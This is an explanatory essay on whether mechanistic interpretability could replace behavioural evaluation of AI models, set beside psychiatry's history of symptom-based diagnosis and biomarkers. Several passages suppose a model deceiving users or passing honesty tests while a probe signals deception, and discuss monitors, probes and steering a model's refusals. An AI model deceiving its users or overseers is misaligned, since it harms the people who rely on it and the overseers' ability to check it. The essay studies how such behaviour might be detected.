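# Will mechanistic interpretability replace behavioural evaluation? What psychiatry's history suggests

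## What are the two ways of assessing a patient or a model?

Psychiatrists diagnose most mental disorders by listening to patients and watching how they behave. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly judge their models by setting them tasks and looking at what they produce. Some researchers in both fields also want to know what underlies the behaviour. Biological psychiatrists have searched the brain, blood and genes for more than a century. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, study the computations inside an AI model that produce its behaviour. Psychiatrists have long asked whether this kind of inspection could one day replace judgements based on behaviour, but the question is new in AI.

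The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They are neural networks, very large mathematical functions that turn input text into output text. Developers choose the training procedure and data, but a model learns its behaviour from training rather than from rules they write, so they have to find out afterwards what it can do and how it tends to behave.

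### Testing what a model does

A behavioural evaluation treats the model as a closed box. Evaluators run the model on a set of inputs and score the outputs, either against an answer key or by having a person or another model grade them. In a mathematics benchmark, they compare the model's final answers with the correct ones. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful outputs and record when they succeed. Any reasoning the model writes out before its answer also counts as output.

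*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes behavioural evaluation formally. The model is a function *f*, and the evaluator sees only pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) for inputs *x* in a finite test set. The method is fast and inexpensive because it only requires running the model and checking the results. The difficulty is that people care about what the model will do on inputs outside the test set, and they have to infer that from the inputs inside it. Two models can give identical answers to every test question while computing them differently, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that fails on other inputs.

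### Reading and altering what is inside

An internals-based assessment judges a model from its weights or its activations. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one point in its computation, and it changes with every input. Very loosely, the weights are like a brain's wiring and the activations are like its activity at a given moment.

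Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, the model keeps a running list of numbers. Every layer reads the lists, computes something from them and adds the result back in, so that the list at any layer equals the initial encoding of the input plus everything the layers have written so far. A researcher with access to the model can copy out any of these lists exactly. (Outsiders usually have no such access to a commercial model.)

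The copied numbers mean little on their own. A single neuron, one entry in such a list, often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction in the space of possible activations, that corresponds to a concept. Barez and colleagues say that the strength of the pattern should predict when the concept is present, and that changing the pattern should change the behaviour associated with the concept. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. In one well-known example, two components work together to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts "B" when "A" appears again.

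Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain behaviour in terms of a model's internal parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one common approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler pieces, form hypotheses about what each piece does, and test them. For example, a small transformer that had learned to add numbers on a clock face surprisingly used a Fourier transform, a technique based on waves, rather than carrying as a person would. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to support claims about cause and effect.

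Internals-based assessment is the broader category, because it also includes tools that only read a model's activations. The most common is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property from activations. Steering changes the activations. To steer a model's tendency to refuse requests, researchers average its activations over prompts it refuses, then subtract the average over prompts it answers, which gives a direction, *v*. They then replace an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the size of the change, and check whether the model refuses more often, or less often when α is negative.

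### Symptoms, signs, syndromes and biomarkers

Medicine distinguishes between symptoms and signs. A symptom is something the patient reports, such as hearing voices or feeling hopeless. A sign is something the clinician can observe, such as slowed speech. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, states that a clinician's rating cannot directly assess symptoms that only the patient knows about. Somebody therefore has to ask the patient about those symptoms.

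A syndrome is a cluster of signs and symptoms that tend to occur together and follow a characteristic course. The DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines mental disorders as syndromes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychiatry* (2010) explains that grouping patients this way involves no specific claim about what causes their condition. A diagnosis often requires only some of the symptoms on a list, so two people with the same diagnosis may have no symptoms in common.

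A biomarker is a measurable biological characteristic that doctors or researchers use to detect or track a condition, such as the level of a protein in the blood or a pattern on a brain scan. The *BEST* glossary excludes measures of "how an individual feels, functions, or survives", so a depression questionnaire is not a biomarker. Biomarkers also serve different purposes. Guest, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *From case-control averages to validated subgroups*, give troponin as an example of a diagnostic marker (for heart attacks) and HbA1c as one for monitoring (in diabetes). *BEST* recognises seven such categories, and *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, a position paper on clinical trials, adds that regulators expect every biomarker to have a defined "context of use", a statement of what it is for. This requirement is sensible because a blood test that tracks the course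 of an illness well may be useless for detecting it.

*Model Medicine* (2026), which proposes a clinical framework for AI models, compares signs to faults that people observe in a model's outputs, such as bias, and symptoms to faults in its internal workings. The second comparison is strained because patients report their symptoms to the doctor, whereas researchers have to measure a model's internal faults. Internal faults are therefore closer to biomarkers. The better counterpart to a symptom is the model's own account of itself, including the reasoning it writes. Because that account is an output, it belongs with the behavioural evidence, as a patient's report does.

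### How good is a test?

Reliability is how far repeated assessments of the same case agree. Two psychiatrists who interview the same patient should reach the same diagnosis, and a model should get roughly the same score when evaluators repeat a test. Validity is how far an assessment picks out something real that predicts cause, course or response to treatment. An assessment can be reliable without being valid. For example, doctors can all agree that a patient has chest pain, but the pain could come from any of several conditions. Similarly, a probe for parts of speech might give identical readings on every run while relying on word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

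Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, which provides the accepted verdict on each case. In *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues define a reference standard as the best available test or testing strategy for a condition in a particular population, and add that it is rarely perfectly accurate.

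Two numbers come out of the comparison. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. Neither of them answers the question that a doctor or a safety team faces when an alarm goes off, which is how likely the alarm is to be right. The name for that probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends on a third number as well: the base rate, or prevalence, meaning the share of the tested population that really has the condition. *On the formalism of the screening paradox* derives it from Bayes' theorem:

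positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the share of the whole population that the test flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share that it flags by mistake.

In an invented example, a monitor screens 10,000 conversations for deception by a model, and the model is deceptive in 100 of them, a base rate of 1%. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive conversations. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of about 15%. If the model had been deceptive in 2,000 conversations, the same monitor would have raised 1,800 correct alarms and 400 false ones, and its positive predictive value would have been about 82%.

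The positive predictive value of real tests varies just as widely. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite figures from Germany's public health institute for rapid coronavirus tests with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. A positive result was correct 2.0% of the time when 5 people in 10,000 had the infection, and 81.6% of the time when 1 in 10 had it. In a small survey, they gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered incorrectly, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that also took account of confidence. A classic error is to mistake the sensitivity for the positive predictive value. This mistake would be easy to make in AI safety, where some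 of the faults that people most want to catch may be very rare.

### Markers and mechanisms

A marker goes along with a condition, whereas a mechanism is a known cause of it. C-reactive protein, which rises in the blood during inflammation, is higher on average in people with schizophrenia or major depression than in healthy people. But Guest and colleagues list obesity, smoking and infection among other things that affect it, and a raised level does not explain why a particular person is ill. In anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis, by contrast, the patient's own antibodies attack a receptor on nerve cells. Patients may first come to doctors with psychosis, and the doctors reclassify them once a laboratory finds the antibody, because it causes the disease.

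A marker can be very useful even if it does not cause the disease. Troponin, for example, leaks out of damaged heart muscle and does not cause heart attacks, but emergency departments rely on it to diagnose them.

Many of the internals-based tools in AI safety work, especially probes, are markers. If a probe can detect deception from a model's activations, then the activations contain information related to deception, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, and Sharkey and colleagues likewise class what probes detect as correlations. Looking inside a model therefore doesn't guarantee a mechanistic explanation, just as a blood test doesn't guarantee a biological one.

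Researchers can test whether a marker is a cause by intervening. They might delete the direction that the probe found and check whether the behaviour changes. If it does, something they deleted influences the behaviour, but this is much weaker than finding a mechanism, which would explain how the model produces the behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same behaviour by another route.

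### Three jobs for a new method

Specialists in medical testing have long distinguished between the roles a new test might play. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) names three: replacement, triage and add-on. *Targeted test evaluation* defines each role. A triage test comes before the existing test and determines who receives it. An add-on test comes after the existing test and improves the accuracy of the whole procedure. A replacement takes the existing test's place because it is more accurate, less invasive, cheaper or easier to use.

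These roles describe where a test comes in a sequence. For psychiatry and AI, classifying assessments by purpose is more useful, because "replacing" behavioural assessment could mean taking over any of three tasks: screening for a problem, explaining it, or setting the standard by which people judge a case.

Screening means finding the cases that deserve a closer look. A marker is enough for this if it takes few resources to use, misses little and doesn't raise too many false alarms. A developer could screen a model's conversations entirely with probes without anyone understanding why the model misbehaves. Full mechanistic analysis is much less suited to screening. Barez and colleagues regard it as a complement to behavioural evaluation and not a full replacement, largely because it takes so much computing and researcher time. That objection matters most in screening, where there are many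 cases, but it hardly applies to a tool like a probe, which needs little of either.

Explanation requires a mechanism. Behaviour narrows down the possible reasons why a patient hears voices or why a model deceived a user, but different causes can lead to the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues see the strongest need for mechanistic methods in this kind of work. They also include verifying that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

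Setting the standard is the most demanding of the jobs, because the method that does it determines which result counts as correct when the two disagree. Suppose a model passes every behavioural test of honesty while a probe keeps signalling deception. The probe has raised a false alarm if the behavioural tests are the standard, but the tests have missed a dishonest model if the probe is. More comparisons between the two will not show which should be the standard, since whichever one is used is correct by definition.

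Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, proposed a way around this problem. They suggested that investigators concentrate on cases where the old and new tests disagree and bring in a "fair umpire", which is further evidence that can be imperfect but must not favour either test. The umpire can be how patients fare later or how they respond to treatment. For an AI model, it might be the model's behaviour after release, so the comparison would still rely on behavioural evidence.

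Medicine has little settled procedure for establishing a new reference standard. White and colleagues screened 5,396 studies for methods of doing so and found only 13 that qualified. Six of those set a standard for a specific condition, five of them by combining several tests.

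## Why does psychiatry diagnose by symptoms?

### Kraepelin's second choice

Psychiatrists came to rely on symptoms as a fallback. During the nineteenth century, doctors in other branches of medicine learned to tell diseases apart by examining organs after death, because symptoms alone were often not enough. Psychiatrists such as Theodor Meynert and Emil Kraepelin tried the same approach with the brain but mostly failed, as Ghaemi and Ruffalo recount in Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026). Dementia was an exception. According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, Kraepelin and Alois Alzheimer worked on separating it from other mental illnesses using biological indicators.

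For most other patients, Kraepelin fell back on what he could observe while they were alive. His textbooks, published between 1883 and 1927, grouped illnesses by their symptoms and by how they progressed. The course of an illness could separate patients whose symptoms were similar. Two people might arrive at an asylum hearing voices, but one would recover between episodes while the other steadily declined. Kraepelin called the first illness manic-depressive insanity and the second dementia praecox, now known as schizophrenia. He still thought of mental illnesses as distinct conditions with a biological basis, as the psychiatrist Awais Aftab explains in *You Aren't In The DSM*. He used symptoms and course as stand-ins for causes he could not find.

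### How often did psychiatrists agree?

American psychiatrists largely ignored this work, and after the Second World War most of their leaders were psychoanalysts. Andreasen (2006), in *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America*, writes that psychoanalysts generally thought classifying patients was fruitless, because they cared about the inner conflict beneath the symptoms. The first two editions of the DSM, from 1952 and 1968, were correspondingly vague. The second described "anxiety neurosis" as anxious over-concern that could extend to panic and occur under any circumstances. It didn't specify how much anxiety a diagnosis required, or how long it had to last.

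The results were poor. In a 1949 study that Aftab cites, three clinicians agreed on a patient's specific diagnosis in only 20% of cases, and on the broad category in only 45%. This made it hard to study both patients and treatments. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* (Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy, 2010) describes a three-day conference that the American Psychiatric Association convened in 1953 to plan research on whether psychiatric therapies worked. The participants concluded that they couldn't judge the therapies because they had no standard criteria for diagnosis or recovery.

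The best-known evidence that diagnoses were unreliable came from hospital statistics. Around 1960, the rate of first admissions for schizophrenia was about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales, after adjusting for age. For manic-depressive psychosis, the rate was about nine times as high in England and Wales, according to *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*. If these differences were real, they would be important clues to what causes the two illnesses. But psychiatrists in the two countries might also have been diagnosing similar patients differently.

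The US-UK Diagnostic Project, whose main report appeared in 1972, set out to determine which explanation was right. According to Gurland, a member of the team, the researchers conducted semi-structured interviews with hospital patients aged 20 to 59, asked psychiatrists to rate videotaped interviews, and systematically examined case records.

In an early comparison, Cooper and colleagues studied consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English mental hospital, diagnosing the patients independently of hospital staff. The two groups of patients differed less in the team's diagnoses than in the staff's, so part of the difference in the hospitals' diagnoses came from how their staff used diagnostic terms. In a study reported in 1971, Robert Kendell and colleagues showed psychiatrists in both countries videotaped interviews with three American and five English patients. For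 some patients, most of the American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia, while most of the British diagnosed manic-depressive illness, a personality disorder or a neurosis. Differences between patients could not explain this disagreement, because everyone had watched the same recordings.

Gurland concluded that differing criteria explained the gap in admission rates. Cooper and colleagues were more cautious and thought the patients in their two hospitals really differed to some extent. Both agreed that national diagnostic habits had distorted the statistics.

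A more famous study from the same period is much weaker evidence. In 1973, the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that eight healthy people had gained admission to 12 psychiatric hospitals by claiming to hear a voice saying words such as "thud". Almost all were diagnosed with schizophrenia, and they stayed for an average of 19 days even though they stopped pretending once inside. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer objected that being fooled by a liar is little evidence of how well doctors diagnose people who are really seeking help. In *More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer, 1976), he quoted a colleague's comparison with someone who secretly drinks a quart of blood and vomits it up in an emergency room. The staff would diagnose a bleeding ulcer, and nobody would conclude that doctors can't recognise ulcers. Aftab adds that the journalist Susannah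 Cahalan has since exposed the study as largely fraudulent.

But Spitzer did not defend psychiatrists' record with real patients. He cited a review of pre-1972 research, which found satisfactory reliability for only three categories: mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism.

### Writing the rules down

The effort to fix diagnosis began at Washington University in St. Louis, one of the few American departments where psychoanalysts were not in charge. In 1970, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed a way to check whether a diagnosis corresponds to a real condition. If it does, patients who receive it should resemble one another in ways that weren't used to diagnose them. Andreasen lists the main checks, which psychiatrists call validators: whether the condition runs in families, whether it follows a characteristic course, whether patients respond similarly to treatment, and whether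 laboratory tests support the diagnosis, in the rare cases where such tests were possible.

Guze and his colleagues had already tried some of these checks on criteria for alcoholism, which they applied to people convicted of crimes. Those who met the criteria were more likely to have relatives with alcoholism, and they reoffended more often over the next three years. When the researchers interviewed people again eight or nine years after the original study, 74% of those first diagnosed as alcoholic received the same diagnosis.

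The department then wrote explicit criteria for a range of disorders. John Feighner, a trainee, had suggested a review of the literature, but he and five colleagues spent about nine months drafting rules instead. They published the Feighner criteria, which covered 14 disorders, in 1972.

Their definition of depression illustrates what an operational criterion is, namely a rule that tells the clinician exactly what to look for and how much of it is enough. The patient had to have a low mood and, for a definite diagnosis, at least five of eight further symptoms:

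- poor appetite or weight loss
- sleeping too little or too much
- tiredness
- agitation or slowing down
- loss of interest, including in sex
- guilt or self-reproach
- trouble thinking or concentrating
- thoughts of death or suicide

There are 93 ways to have at least five of these eight symptoms, and two patients with exactly five each might share only two. Guze thought this was appropriate, because psychiatric disorders rarely have a defining feature that every patient shares. The current DSM rule for major depression similarly requires five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest.

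The list's origins were not very scientific. Feighner had relied on a 1957 paper by Walter Cassidy and colleagues, who required six symptoms out of ten. When another psychiatrist later asked Cassidy how he had chosen six, he replied, "It sounded about right." The St. Louis group dropped constipation from Cassidy's list because most constipated people are not depressed, and added guilt because it was prominent in surveys of patients. These are sensible reasons, but Kendler and colleagues, two of whom worked in the department at the time, know of no study in which the group compared its cutoff of five symptoms with any other.

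Spitzer and his colleague Jean Endicott then worked with Robins to expand the criteria into the Research Diagnostic Criteria (RDC), which covered more disorders. Spitzer also led the task force that wrote DSM-III, published in 1980, and persuaded its members to use criteria of this kind throughout. The text describing the disorders grew from 38 pages to 295. The manual took no position on what caused most disorders, because the causes were unknown. According to the introduction, most of the criteria rested on clinical judgement and had "not yet been fully validated".

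Explicit rules could not protect psychiatrists from false information. Spitzer worked out that Rosenhan's pretend patients would still have been diagnosed with "probable" schizophrenia under the Research Diagnostic Criteria (RDC).

### Did agreement improve?

Raw percentages of agreement can mislead, because two psychiatrists will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of reliability in this field, corrects for that:

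κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 20 of them. If they chose at random, both would say yes 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would say no 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree about 80 patients, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Despite agreeing about 80% of the patients, they both diagnose depression in only 10 of the 30 whom at least one of them considers depressed.

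Early results with explicit criteria were impressive. Using a draft of the RDC with 68 inpatients at his New York hospital, Spitzer reported a kappa of 0.88 for schizophrenia. The field trials for DSM-III, in which clinicians tried out the new criteria, also produced high figures, but those for DSM-5, published in 2013, did not. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sets of field trials with two studies from the 1970s: a review by Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss, and a test of early criteria by John Helzer and colleagues.

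| Diagnosis | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III trials, 1980 | DSM-5 trials, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Depression | 0.41* | 0.55 | 0.83* | 0.28 |
| Mania or bipolar I disorder | 0.41* | 0.82 | 0.83* | 0.56 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

*One figure for all mood disorders together.

The studies differed in design, so the table doesn't prove that psychiatrists got worse. In the DSM-5 trials, for example, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, and a patient may give different answers on different days. But these numbers show little sign of lasting improvement. The standards also changed. Spitzer and Fleiss considered a kappa satisfactory only above 0.7, whereas the DSM-5 researchers called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Agreement on schizophrenia was good enough to meet the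 newer standard, but agreement on depression was still too low.

Boberg and colleagues also asked 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose written cases, so that every doctor who saw a case had the same information. Pairs of doctors agreed about 55% of the time. Their reliability was 0.48 on a statistic with the same scale as kappa, and experienced doctors did not do significantly better than new ones. Most of the disagreement was over schizophrenia and related disorders. In one case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 37% of doctors chose that diagnosis and 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder. For the case of depression, 88% chose the right diagnosis, which suggests that the low kappa for depression in the DSM-5 trials was due more to less typical patients or to the interviews. The researchers didn't tell the doctors to work through the official criteria,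 so the study measures how doctors diagnose in practice. Reliability might be higher if doctors followed the criteria.

### A biological turn without a biological discovery

DSM-III came out just as American psychiatrists were abandoning psychoanalysis for biology. The historian Anne Harrington (2023) argues in *Mental Health's Stalled (Biological) Revolution* that, contrary to the popular account, no breakthrough in understanding the brain led to this change. The drugs that biological psychiatrists celebrated in the 1980s dated from the 1950s, and clinicians had discovered them largely by chance. The most important research on how these drugs affect brain chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin was also decades old, and nobody had declared a revolution at the time.

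In Harrington's account, psychiatry's reputation declined. Psychiatrists had backed a plan to move patients out of state hospitals and into community care. The number of patients in these hospitals fell from about 560,000 in 1955 to 160,000 in 1977, but the community services were inadequate, and many former patients ended up in dreary boarding houses, on the streets or in jail. Feminists and gay activists attacked psychoanalytic ideas, while insurers asked why they should pay for treatment that hardly looked like medicine. Biological psychiatrists offered to make the field medical again. They gained the support of families whom psychoanalysts had blamed for causing a relative's schizophrenia.

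Four years before DSM-III, Spitzer wrote that psychiatric diagnosis was "woefully inadequate" for understanding what goes wrong in mental disorders. But he pointed to controlled studies showing that different treatments worked best for schizophrenia, depression and mania, and to evidence that separate genetic factors influenced them. Biological psychiatrists therefore had some grounds for treating these as different conditions, even though they didn't know what caused any of them.

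### Reliability without validity

The leaders of DSM-III hoped that once doctors agreed on definitions, researchers could test and correct them. Ghaemi and Ruffalo complain that this never happened because the leaders of DSM-IV and DSM-5 refused major changes, and they fear that the next edition will repeat the mistake even if it makes room for biomarkers. They calculate that DSM-III turned 14 valid diagnoses into 292, which would make 95% of them invalid. These numbers are doubtful, because Aftab cites a count of 228 diagnoses in DSM-III, and an unvalidated diagnosis may still turn out to be valid. But the complaint doesn't depend on the exact figure. Andreasen made a similar one twenty years earlier, writing that the DSM had given researchers a common set of names, "but probably the wrong one".

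The committees' caution was part of the problem, but the evidence also conflicted. Robins and Guze's approach works best when the validators agree, and by the 1990s researchers could see that they often didn't. For example, studies of patients' relatives suggested that schizophrenia was a broad spectrum of conditions, whereas studies of patients' outcomes suggested a narrower illness. A committee trying to make the diagnosis more valid would have had to choose which evidence to follow.

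The main defence of the criteria is that they made research comparable. George Murphy, who worked in the St. Louis department, recalled that the quality of American research papers had visibly improved within two years of the Feighner criteria: "We were now all speaking the same language!" He was not a neutral judge, but other researchers had cited the criteria 4,731 times by July 2009, more than a third of them from outside the United States. Aftab also notes that, across large groups, DSM diagnoses correlate with the course of illness and the response to treatment. Ghaemi and Ruffalo reply that shared definitions are worse than useless if they are false.

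The defence is stronger for research on treatments than for research on causes. To test a drug, researchers mostly need patients like those doctors will later treat, and shared criteria help them recruit such patients. Researchers looking for a cause need patients whose illness has the same cause, which counting symptoms doesn't guarantee. Boberg and colleagues warn that inconsistent diagnosis can hide the mechanisms of a disorder by mixing different patients together.

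It also limits how accurate any new biological test can appear, because the reference standard is usually a psychiatrist's diagnosis. In the invented example above, if one psychiatrist's diagnoses were the standard, the other's would have a sensitivity of 50%.

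## Where did biological tests succeed, and did doctors stop examining behaviour?

Researchers have found a biological basis for several conditions that can look psychiatric. In general paresis, anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, narcolepsy type 1 and Alzheimer's disease, doctors can now check a diagnosis against biological evidence instead of relying on another doctor's opinion as the reference standard. They still examine behaviour in all four.

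### General paresis

General paresis, or general paralysis of the insane, is a late form of syphilis that destroys the brain. Patients developed delusions, dementia and paralysis, and usually died within a few years. *The Pathology of General Paralysis of the Insane* (1906), a report of lectures by the Scottish asylum pathologist W. Ford Robertson, attributes nearly 2,000 deaths a year in English and Scottish asylums to the disease.

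Doctors had suspected syphilis for decades, because almost every patient had had it. But the dementia began about 20 years after infection on average, according to *Historic evidence to support a causal relationship between spirochetal infections and Alzheimer's*, and the usual syphilis drugs didn't help. Many doctors therefore called the illness "parasyphilitic", meaning that it depended on an earlier syphilis infection but wasn't syphilis itself. Robertson doubted that it depended on syphilis at all. He blamed a bacterium resembling the one that causes diphtheria, and thought the infection probably started in the gut.

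The Wassermann test of 1906 strengthened the evidence that syphilis caused the illness. Laboratory workers mixed a patient's blood serum or spinal fluid with an extract of syphilitic liver and looked for an antibody reaction. In *Syphilis and the Paretic Group* (1910), Roberts was confident that syphilis caused practically all cases. In 1913, Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis organism in patients' brains. *The Passing of Parasyphilis* (1914) reports that Noguchi eventually found it in 48 of 200 cases. A 24% detection rate would be poor for a diagnostic test, but it was strong evidence about the cause, because the organism should not have been in the brain at all if the illness were only an after-effect of syphilis.

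The Wassermann test remained a marker. The antibodies it detects react with fatty substances in the liver extract, which healthy tissue also contains. Researchers tried to bring the test closer to the cause by using an extract made from a pure culture of the organism, but the original extract was better for diagnosis, according to Williamson (1913), in *Pathology*.

A positive Wassermann test was not enough to diagnose general paresis. In a 1913 survey, R. R. Ivey, a doctor in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, tested 706 Black psychiatric patients, and a journal summarised the results under the title *Wassermann Reaction among Insane Negroes* (1914). All 17 patients with general paresis tested positive, but so did 175 of the others. As a test for paresis, it had a sensitivity of 100% in this small group and a positive predictive value of only about 9%. Many of the 175 may have had syphilis, but a person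 can have both syphilis and an unrelated mental illness.

Doctors had to work out which patients' symptoms came from the infection, and spinal fluid helped because it reflects what is happening around the brain. *Cerebro-Spinal Lymphocytes in General Paralysis of the Insane* (1909) describes seven patients with dementia praecox whose fluid contained no more white blood cells than normal, and two with general paralysis whose counts were raised. But in *Diagnosis of Syphilis by Laboratory Methods*, Morton (1915) told doctors to supplement laboratory results with clinical experience, because the results were sometimes misleading.

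Biological research completely explained the cause of general paresis. Syphilis infection also became part of the standard for diagnosing it, since nobody without syphilis can have the disease. The blood test was useful for screening too, because a negative result made paresis unlikely. Penicillin, which doctors began using against syphilis in the 1940s, made paresis so rare in many countries that doctors may not think to order the test. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical and neuropsychological characteristics of general paresis misdiagnosed as primary psychiatric disease*, warn that doctors often misdiagnose patients whose symptoms are psychiatric, even though early treatment can cure them.

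### Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis

Patients with this disease who first seem psychotic often develop seizures, strange movements of the face and limbs, and loss of consciousness within weeks. In 2007, the neurologist Josep Dalmau and colleagues described 12 women with this pattern. All had a tumour called a teratoma, usually in the ovary, and antibodies against the NMDA receptor, a protein that nerve cells use to receive signals. Teratomas can contain nerve tissue, so the immune system may have attacked the tumour first and then the brain. Most of the women who had their tumours removed recovered or improved, and their antibody levels fell. Later studies found that many patients have no tumour.

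Laboratories test for the antibody by adding a patient's spinal fluid or blood to cells that carry the receptor and checking whether antibodies stick to them. In a 2014 study of 250 patients, Núria Gresa-Arribas and colleagues found the antibody in everyone's spinal fluid but in only about 86% of blood samples. The 100% detection rate in spinal fluid is partly circular, because the antibody is part of the disease's definition.

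An international group led by Francesc Graus published diagnostic criteria in 2016. Doctors can make a "probable" diagnosis without the antibody if at least four of six groups of symptoms appear within three months and a brain-wave recording or spinal fluid test is abnormal. The six groups are:

- psychiatric symptoms or trouble thinking
- speech problems
- seizures
- abnormal movements
- reduced consciousness
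- failures of automatic functions such as breathing

A diagnosis is "definite" only when the patient has the antibody and at least one of these groups of symptoms, and doctors have ruled out other explanations.

The antibody alone is therefore not enough for a diagnosis. Healthy people sometimes have antibodies in their blood that bind to the receptor, often of a different class from those that cause the disease, and antibodies in the blood may not reach the brain in harmful amounts. The disease is also rare, affecting perhaps one or two people in a million each year. If a blood test wrongly flagged 1 healthy person in 1,000, screening a million people would produce about 1,000 false alarms for one or two real cases.

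Biology explains this disease and largely sets the standard for diagnosing it, but doctors screen for it by symptoms. Symptoms can also justify urgent treatment, since the "probable" category lets doctors start suppressing the immune system before the antibody result arrives.

### Narcolepsy type 1

People with narcolepsy type 1 are extremely sleepy during the day. Many also have cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle strength triggered by emotions such as amusement, and vivid hallucinations as they fall asleep. Doctors can mistake these hallucinations for psychosis.

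Researchers found the cause of narcolepsy partly by studying animals. In 1998, two groups independently discovered a brain chemical, which one named hypocretin and the other orexin. The next year, researchers traced inherited narcolepsy in dogs to a faulty receptor for this chemical, and others found that mice unable to make it had similar attacks. In 2000, Seiji Nishino and colleagues could not detect hypocretin in the spinal fluid of seven of nine patients with narcolepsy, and post-mortem studies showed that patients had lost most of the cells that make it. The immune system probably destroys these cells, but researchers don't yet know exactly how.

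The test measures hypocretin in spinal fluid, and the usual cutoff is 110 picograms per millilitre, about a third of the normal level. Emmanuel Mignot and colleagues reported in 2002 that this cutoff had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 99% for narcolepsy with cataplexy. They chose the cutoff by comparing hypocretin levels with a diagnosis based on symptoms and sleep tests. In 2014, however, sleep specialists revised their classification to let the hypocretin test overrule the clinical diagnosis, so that a very sleepy patient with low hypocretin has narcolepsy type 1 even without cataplexy.

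Patients' later behaviour supported the change. Some people with low hypocretin and no cataplexy develop cataplexy years later, whereas people with normal levels rarely do. Later behaviour served here as the kind of "fair umpire" that Glasziou and colleagues recommended. The diagnosis still requires sleepiness, and many patients never have the spinal fluid test because typical cataplexy and a measurement of how quickly they fall asleep during daytime naps are enough.

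### Testing for Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease is far more common than the other three. Alois Alzheimer described its two characteristic brain changes early in the twentieth century. Fragments of a protein called amyloid clump into plaques between nerve cells, and another protein, tau, forms tangles inside the cells. For most of the century, doctors could confirm these changes only after death. *Modernizing diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* describes criteria from 1984 that let doctors diagnose "probable" Alzheimer's from symptoms but reserved "definite" for cases confirmed by autopsy. Doctors often ignored the distinction.

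Genetics provides the best evidence that amyloid helps cause the disease. Rare mutations in genes involved in producing amyloid almost always lead to dementia. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and almost all have plaques and tangles by their mid-40s. But most patients have neither Down syndrome nor one of these mutations, and researchers understand much less about what starts the process in them.

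Doctors can now look for the changes in three ways. They can inject a tracer that sticks to amyloid and scan the brain with positron emission tomography (PET), measure amyloid and tau in spinal fluid, or measure them in blood. The most useful blood marker is p-tau217, a form of tau whose level begins to rise at about the time amyloid becomes visible on a scan.

*Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers validated these tests. Readings of one type of PET scan had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 100% when compared with autopsies done within a year of the scan. Regulators then approved spinal fluid tests by comparing them with PET scans, and the approved tests had sensitivities of 85% to 88% and specificities of 93% to 94%. Researchers compare blood tests with scans or spinal fluid tests. No regulator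 has used symptoms as the reference standard for approving an Alzheimer's biomarker, whereas most depression researchers still score biological tests against symptoms.

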